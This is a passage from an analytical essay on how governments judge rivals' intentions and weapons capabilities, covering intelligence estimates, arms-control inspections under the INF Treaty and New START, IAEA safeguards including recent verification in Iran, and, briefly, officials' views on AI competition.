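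Many refusals in the shorter game were reasonable because proposers offered $0.63 on average, less than the $0.73 a responder should accept, and only $0.56 before they had practice. Part of the conflict therefore came from proposers who asked for too much while they were still the weaker side. In the longer game, responders accepted more than a third of the first offers that, according to the model, they should have refused. A government facing a rising rival may likewise be slower to fight than the theory of preventive war implies.

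### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

Unlike participants in an experiment, whose evidence is chosen for them, officials have to decide which evidence deserves attention. Keren Yarhi-Milo studied those decisions in about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She compared leaders' judgments with those of their intelligence agencies, looking at British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

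The agencies inferred an adversary's intentions mainly from its armed forces, including the number and type of its weapons and how quickly they were increasing. Leaders gave more weight to personal impressions and dramatic events, which they interpreted in light of what they already believed. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over a series of meetings that began in 1985. American intelligence agencies, which concentrated on Soviet forces, were slower to conclude that Soviet aims had changed.

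Members of the same administration could also disagree about a single event. When the Soviet Union intervened in the Horn of Africa in 1977–78, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took it as evidence of expansionist aims, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was exploiting a regional conflict. Carter's view changed most sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

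Yarhi-Milo attributes the difference between leaders and analysts partly to their jobs. Intelligence agencies spend years learning to count and assess weapons, so they trust the evidence they know best. Leaders have little time and remember vivid information, and a conversation with a rival is more vivid than a table of missile numbers. Personal impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came away from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

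This makes signalling harder than it is in the models, where the other side always notices a costly action. Scrapping missiles might reassure analysts while a president waits for a different tone from the rival's leader. Inspection reports consist largely of the evidence that analysts prefer, so a treaty may need both inspectors and regular meetings between leaders. Three cases from two democracies can't show how common the pattern is, and the files contain only what officials chose to write down. Unlike surveys, though, the cases involve people making real decisions.

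*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even when the analysis controlled for the presidents' own views.

Feeling powerful may also make officials more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* combines experiments with a text analysis of Cold War documents from the US government. In the documents, a stronger sense of American power was associated with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. In an experiment, rising power increased perceived threat compared with declining power. In the models of preventive war, fear arises mainly in the declining state, so they may underestimate how threatened a rising state feels.

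### What officials think about rivals and AI

There is much less evidence on how officials judge a rival's aims in AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, interviewed senior national security figures and some experts on the economics of AI for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). Those the paper quotes include Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

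The interviews deal more with capability and progress than with intentions. None of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting how AI would affect security. Danzig thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. If he is right, a government could know exactly how good a rival's AI models were and still misjudge what the rival's army could do with them.

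Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack pre-emptively if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's advance. They also suggest that AI might eventually predict human behaviour well enough to approximate what leaders said in a secret meeting. This would make intentions less private, but the idea is speculative, and a leader who distrusts analysts' reports might also distrust the AI's.

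The people quoted by name come from American institutions, so their answers don't show how Chinese officials see American aims. OpenAI also competes in the race the interviews were about. Asking officials in both countries the same survey questions, as the experiments did with the public, would be more informative, though officials might not answer candidly.

### How far students and survey panels can stand in for governments

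Ordinary participants are a better substitute for officials than critics often suppose. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differ, much of the gap comes from basic differences in the groups' makeup, not from elites' expertise.

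The experiments' artificial setting may matter more than who participates. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues, 2023) found that adding context to a scenario weakened the effect being tested. A bare story about Country X may therefore exaggerate how much a single signal would matter in a crisis, when officials have many other things to consider.

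Players in laboratory games also get a lot of practice. Yoder and Haynes's participants played between 24 and 43 times per session, and Tingley's students moved closer to the model's predictions as they gained experience. Governments rarely face the same rival in the same situation twice, and they often can't find out afterwards whether they judged its intentions correctly.

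## How accurately governments have estimated rivals' weapons programmes

Historians can check old intelligence estimates against what captured documents, defectors and opened archives later revealed. Some of the best-known American estimates were wrong by wide margins, in both directions:

| Subject | American estimate | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Germany might be a year ahead | Germany never built a working reactor |
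| First Soviet atomic bomb, mid-1940s | Most likely in 1953 | Tested in August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1958 | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four launchers in 1961, a few dozen in 1962 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1990 | Much of it unknown | Close to producing a weapon |
| Iraqi chemical weapons, 2002 | 100 to 500 tons | No stockpile |

### Fear of a German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists directing the American bomb programme, reasoned that the Germans could be as much as a year ahead, because they had started with the same facts as the Americans in 1939 and still had plenty of good physicists. He had little evidence of what the Germans were building and was inferring their progress from their capability. By that summer, German officials had decided against an industrial effort to make a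 bomb. In November 1944 American investigators found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how little Germany had achieved.

The historian Vince Houghton still considers the intelligence effort against Germany a success. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that General Leslie Groves had central control of that effort, and that the later effort against the Soviet Union failed because nobody had such control. But according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves wrongly predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

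Uncertainty about Germany's bomb programme helped start and speed up the American one. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty also led the government to put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the programme continued to the end.

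### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. A year later, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. These figures described what Soviet industry could produce if the government ordered it to. In the political debate, people took them as a forecast, and Soviet boasts about mass production made it believable. But Soviet leaders deployed very few of their bulky first missiles and waited for a better design.

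British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans. They came closer to the truth about Soviet intercontinental missiles but did worse on the shorter-range missiles that could hit Britain. The two countries' analysts differed mainly in their assumptions. The Americans eventually used satellite photographs, which began arriving in August 1960, to correct their estimate. By September 1961 it was down to between 10 and 25 launchers.

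CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of its work on the Soviet Union, describes how analysts sometimes hedged towards the worst plausible case. They believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. But Soviet plans were partly a response to American actions, so an overestimate could lead to an American build-up that gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration built a force far larger than the Soviet one. Historians cite a wish to offset that American lead as one motive for the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962.

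However, Wohlstetter (1974), a critic of the idea that exaggerated fears drive arms races, pointed out that American forecasts in the 1960s usually underestimated future Soviet missile numbers.

### Iraq's concealed weapons, 1990–1996

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was close to having a nuclear one. It had hidden the extent and progress of its nuclear programme from the United States. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up these weapons and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

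At first Iraq obstructed the inspectors because it had things to hide. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that Iraqis often delayed them for an hour or two while "cleansing" a site. The penalty for obstruction was seldom worse than continued sanctions or a limited military strike. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American analysts learned from this that Iraq could hide a large programme from inspectors for years.

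The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons left. But Iraq kept the expertise and planned to resume work once sanctions ended. Anyone who said in 2002 that Saddam Hussein still wanted these weapons was therefore right about his intentions, even though Iraq no longer had them.

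### Why Iraq went on obstructing inspectors

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was now protecting himself. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and he had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters.

The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones that protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which was in charge of his personal security, was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to search its buildings and question its staff. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.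 In captured recordings of meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

A competing explanation is that Saddam stayed ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, finds that Iran was the main reason he wanted weapons of mass destruction. A former member of the group, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, says that interviews with senior prisoners revealed two contradictory aims, one of which was to get sanctions lifted by persuading the UN that Iraq had disarmed. *Beware of Dog*, which uses transcripts of the FBI's interrogation of Saddam, considers it a feasible explanation for the contradiction that he wanted to deter Iran and other enemies.

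Iraq mainly obstructed inspections of palaces and the security service, which supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation. A government that wanted to keep Iran guessing could have turned inspectors away from almost any factory or military base. The recordings are also better evidence than the interrogations, because as a prisoner Saddam had reason to present himself as defending his country rather than fearing his own people. But he could have had both motives. Fear for his safety explains why he blocked particular inspections, and fear of Iran might explain why he was in no hurry to remove the remaining doubt.

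Admitting past violations was risky too. The article *Cheater's Dilemma* examines the problem Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 to 2003 in deciding how much to reveal. A full confession might have ended the sanctions, but every new admission also proved that earlier declarations had been false.

### How Washington interpreted the obstruction

Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his security, but this did not change the official view. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the combined judgement of American intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

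According to Coe and Vaynman's summary, the US commission that investigated the failure found in 2005 that the agencies had relied almost entirely on presumption when they judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Iraq had been good at hiding things, so analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence. This reasoning was sensible after 1995, but it meant that a lack of evidence could hardly count in Iraq's favour.

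UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Before they returned in November 2002, an article for the Arms Control Association predicted that inspections under the existing rules and regime were "doomed to fail". The inspectors then carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA said it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

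Bayes' rule shows why these findings might have reassured so few people in Washington. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons. If the official thought inspectors would find such weapons 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a search that found nothing should have lowered the official's confidence to about 49%. But if the official thought inspectors would find well-hidden weapons only 20% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate, the same result should have lowered it only to about 88%.

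Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have satisfied the United States and avoided the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost, despite an insurgency. But the group had advantages that inspectors would have lacked, since it worked in an occupied country and could question captured leaders. Their claim also assumes that Washington would have accepted a disarmed Saddam, although removing him had been official American policy since 1998. More access would have corrected the estimate, but it might not have prevented the invasion.

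### What happens when researchers count many estimates

Political scientists have studied whether these cases are typical. *Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines American errors. *Misunderestimation* (2006) covered 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found far more overestimates than either underestimates or correct estimates. *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile of Montgomery, reports that the United States overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of 16 countries.

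Montgomery mainly blames policy for distorting the analysis. His example is North Korea, where warnings about a uranium enrichment programme grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. The profile called that assessment dubious, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, so the warnings may have been less exaggerated than the profile suggested. Politics seems to have affected other estimates too, since CIA reports tended to overestimate the Soviet nuclear arsenal under more hawkish presidents.

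Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted a judgement as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened, or less than even odds to something that did not. Almost 80% were correct. The rate rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960, and mostly stayed above 80% after that. These counts follow from the percentages in Miller's online appendix:

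| Correct judgements | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that a country would seek nuclear weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Predicted that it would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| Expressed complete certainty, either way | 7 of 15 | 61 of 66 |

The errors also changed direction. Of the 22 errors in 1957–58, 18 were overestimates, such as predictions that Sweden, Japan or Canada would seek the bomb. Of the 21 errors from 1960 onward, 13 were underestimates.

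Miller concludes that the estimates improved because analysts learned from their early failures. Accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, but by only 14 points for the others, a rise that could be due to chance. Satellites do not explain the improvement, because they photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates that improved were mainly of Japan and American allies in Europe. But his sample has limits. Four countries account for 73 of the 199 judgements, and a further 54 were too vague to score. Predicting that a country would not seek the bomb was also fairly likely to be right, because few did.

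Alexander Bollfrass compared the records of several countries and gives a more favourable account in Good Authority. He calculates that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, and continental European ones about half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree this much partly because they count different things. An agency that misjudges one country's programme for a few years and then gets it right for twenty may have one failed case but many correct estimates. The period also matters, because counting from the 1960s leaves out the false predictions of the late 1950s. Neither point fully explains why one finds mostly overestimates and the other mostly underestimates, so the direction of the typical error remains unsettled.

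### Why failures are easier to find than successes

Legislatures and journalists investigate surprises but seldom examine estimates that proved right. Suppose that agencies make 200 estimates and get 160 right. If every failure leads to an inquiry but only one success in 20 gets a published history, readers will find 40 failures and eight successes. The agencies will appear to be wrong 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

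This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014), want agencies to score their estimates systematically instead of relying on inquiries into famous failures. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, made an early attempt at such scoring. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (2016) quotes his view that no question about estimates was more legitimate than how often they were right, "and none could be harder to answer".

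Counting every available estimate reduces the problem but does not remove it, because researchers can use only the documents that governments have released. An accurate warning can also look like a mistake if it leads to action. If analysts warn that an ally is moving towards a bomb and their government talks the ally out of it, the warning will count as an overestimate.

### Which errors more information would have corrected

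Errors about capability are usually the easiest to correct. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies usually described current capabilities accurately, and they were more accurate when they knew more about a country's nuclear facilities. Their main failure concerned a secret uranium enrichment plant that Argentina began building in 1978 and announced in 1983. According to a former Argentine official, an American diplomat asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and his hosts took him on a false visit with everything camouflaged. More access would have corrected this error, as it corrected errors about Iraq after 1991.

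More information helps less with predicting a programme's progress than with counting existing weapons, because progress depends on decisions that the government may not have made yet. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India exploded a device in 1974 but had no such arsenal until around 1990. The analysts knew about India's reactors but misjudged how soon India could use them for a bomb and how much it wanted one. The mistaken estimates behind the missile gap were easier to correct, because by 1961 analysts were estimating how many launchers already existed, and they could count those in satellite images.

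Intentions were the hardest thing to assess. Analysts admitted uncertainty about what the Indian and Argentine governments wanted far more often than about what they could do. Bollfrass found that more raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably improve the assessments. Before India's 1974 test, American and British analysts assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although India had openly said that its agreements did not rule out a peaceful nuclear explosion. An American inquiry later found that the few reports pointing to a test had received little attention.

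Miller's results are more encouraging, because estimates of intentions improved most for the countries that agencies had prioritised. The two findings are compatible if extra effort helps mainly when it leads analysts to question their assumptions. Judging whether Sweden wants a bomb in the next ten years is also easier than predicting the month in which India will test one.

Even a correct estimate of intentions may not settle a dispute. In 2007 American agencies judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The judgement covered weapons design and secret enrichment, and a footnote excluded Iran's declared civilian enrichment. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions*, a later study of the episode, recounts how people overlooked that footnote in the public argument. Civilian enrichment could keep bringing Iran closer to a bomb whether or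 not it had decided to build one, so the halt did little to reassure officials who worried about enrichment.

Analysts who can't find out what a rival intends can at least avoid sounding surer than they are. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overconfident in much the same way as the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty.

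## What nuclear inspections and test detection have caught and missed

Treaties can give monitors things that intelligence agencies rarely have, such as declarations to check, the right to visit and instruments inside the other side's plants. States have used such rights in nuclear agreements for more than 50 years. Inspectors have been good at confirming what states declare, but spies, exiles and defectors have more often exposed what states hid.

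### How a factory gate replaced inspection anywhere

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not count them as they counted silos. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections at home, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

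In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive access to just one production plant. The Soviet Union assembled the banned SS-20 missile at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The same plant made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the first stages of the two looked alike. Up to 30 American inspectors watched the plant's gate day and night. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 stage and look inside up to eight missile canisters a year. They also X-rayed part of each missile's second stage, where the two types differed. The scan showed whether a missile was an SS-20 but revealed little about the SS-25's design. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah under the same rules.

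By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, such as keeping missiles it had already built. They accepted this risk because a small hidden stock that the Soviets could not flight-test undetected would have had limited military value.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the best-known violation came later. Russia began flight-testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. According to American officials, Russia first flew it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either test might have been legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a banned weapon. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty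 in 2019. Russia denied the violation. Unilateral monitoring caught the missile, but only after years of testing, and the United States could not publish its best evidence without revealing how it had obtained it.

In *No Losers*, Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, better monitoring would have exposed the violation earlier but would not have removed Russia's motive for it.

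Detecting violations has not always ended cooperation. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement of 1979 by developing the SS-25 and by encrypting missile test data it was supposed to leave readable. The United States knew about both violations, and about the Krasnoyarsk radar, when it negotiated the INF Treaty. The two governments settled these disputes only in 1989.

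### What New START measured, and what is left

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its forces, base by base, with a unique identification number for every missile and bomber. In between, each notified the other of changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair. By early 2023 the two had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

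Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival at a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it and showed them the covered warheads. If the hosts said a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

A few inspections can reveal a good deal if the host can't predict which missiles the inspectors will pick. If a quarter of the missiles each carried one undeclared warhead, ten random checks would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one such missile. If only 5% did, the chance would fall to 40%, but in a force of 300 missiles that would mean just 15 extra warheads, about 1% of the treaty limit. The quota was therefore well suited to catching violations large enough to matter.

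Verification under New START broke down in stages. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections when they stopped them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections restart, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the previous year, and that Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of that time. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

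Each side can still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. It can also watch missile tests with radar and track new construction. But it can't see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and many missiles carry fewer than they could. Putting two more warheads on each of 100 missiles would add 200 warheads with little visible change to the launchers. The treaty's rule against interfering with satellites and similar monitoring has lapsed too.

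Losing a treaty can matter even when one party has been cheating. Egel and Vaynman cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but the flights still gave it information that helped it respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. It could share that information more easily than secret intelligence.

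### How inspectors keep account of nuclear material

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has at each plant, and inspectors measure some of it to check the declaration. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as enough for a first bomb, and calls this amount a *significant quantity*. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and *enrichment* raises that share. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for material that is almost ready for use in a bomb, three months for material in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

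Accounting works well for sealed containers and whole fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well in plants that handle material in bulk. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg. To keep false alarms at 1%, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 186 kg. They would then miss a real loss of 186 kg, enough for 23 bombs, half the time. A real loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 1.3% of the time, compared with 1% when nothing is missing.

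In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted, about 3% of the total. Later reviews explained all but 59 kg, and nobody found evidence of diversion. Because accounts can contain such errors, inspectors at bulk plants also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements, which can show that someone has moved material even when the accounts can't.

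### What the samples from North Korea revealed

The agency made its most impressive detection in North Korea, soon after inspections began there in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sampled the plutonium and the waste.

Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241, with half of it doing so in about 14 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from, which implied that there was more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

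The inspectors could tell that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. They could probably have found out at two sites that American satellite photographs suggested were hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had accepted inspections. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about how long the fuel had been inside. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

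Detection came at least 12 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, and technical measurements supplied most of the evidence. But this evidence was not enough to make North Korea open the two sites, and governments disagreed about how much risk to take to force it to open them.

### Programmes that inspectors did not find

North Korea's false declaration concerned a plant that inspectors were already visiting. Where states built secret plants elsewhere, others usually found them first:

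| Country | Undeclared activity | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Bomb programme of the 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 war |
| Iran | Enrichment plant at Natanz | An exile group named the site in 2002 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Western intelligence, then Libya's own admission in 2003 |
| South Korea | Small enrichment experiments in 2000 | The government's own declaration in 2004 |
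| Syria | Reactor in the eastern desert | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 |

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared ones. While preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed experiments in which its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77%. But the protocol applies only to states that accept it, and inspectors still need a reason to look in a particular place.

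### What inspectors can account for in Iran

Iran had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily but stopped in February 2021. Inspectors kept visiting its declared plants, where they could still catch small irregularities. In January 2023 they found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7% at the underground Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to only 60%. Traces of uranium at several undeclared sites led to years of questions. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over such sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

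Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, the level weapon designers prefer. Each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kg of other uranium in natural uranium, 0.67 kg at 60% enrichment, and 0.11 kg at 90%.

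The 440.9 kg contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg held less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty about this declared stock was too small to conceal enough material for a bomb. Since the attacks, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify any of the stock.

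Even full access had left little time to respond. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Institute for Science and International Security, November 2024) calculated that Iran could make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less, and that inspectors might not notice promptly if Iran delayed their access. The IAEA's goal was to detect such activity within a month, far longer than Iran would need.

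Inspectors left Iran by the end of June 2025. That September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for their return, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded more information. Iran did let inspectors back into undamaged sites. By 27 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The one they had not visited was a power plant at an early stage of construction, with no nuclear material in it. They had visited none of the bombed facilities. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped again.

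In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. In September the European Union regretted that the agency had been unable to inspect anything in Iran during the latest reporting period. Since the February attacks, the only facility that inspectors have visited is the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and in mid-September. Late in 2026, their knowledge stood as follows:

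| Subject | Last firm knowledge | Unknown now |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | Amount, location and condition |
| Other enriched uranium | About 9,430 kg in June 2025 | Amount, location and condition |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Inspected until June 2025, then badly damaged | What equipment still works |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Exact location, status and contents |
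| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Access to workshops until February 2021 | How many Iran has or is making |
| Bushehr power plant | Inspected in September 2026 | Little of concern, since its fuel is low-enriched uranium from Russia |

The Isfahan enrichment plant may be the most worrying item. Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), some diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March that he believed much of the uranium enriched to 60% was in the same tunnels. Commercial satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance, but they can't show whether the vehicles carried uranium, rubble or construction workers.

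The IAEA has lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge* in Iran, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets an inspector trust an earlier count. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained in November that this gap had lasted a year and a half, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Restoring the chain will be difficult even if Iran cooperates fully. If inspectors returned and found 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would still be enough for a bomb, and they might not be able to tell whether Iran had hidden it or an explosion had scattered it.

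A government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide the location of its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, so Iran's refusal is not clear evidence that it is building a bomb. In the autumn, Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, adds that Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked that nobody misuse what inspectors learned. Iran faces a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, because a precise inspection report could serve as a target list.

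When Iran made a similar argument in February, the IAEA replied that the legal duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The agency had already offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging inspections. But in late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of facilities under threat or attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a report from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

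### From three inspections or seven to a worldwide network

Underground nuclear tests are easier to monitor from abroad, because the ground carries their vibrations around the world. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to check ambiguous seismic events, while Washington asked for seven. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 such events a year in the Soviet Union, one of which was a test. Three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of picking the test, and seven a 14% chance. If better seismology had cut the ambiguous events to five, including the test, three inspections would have had a 60% chance. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events instead of picking at random, but improving the instruments could still have achieved more than agreeing on the number of inspections.

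The talks on a complete ban failed, and the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. Daley describes how the possibility of *decoupling*, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, kept the argument going. Opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and containing the debris.

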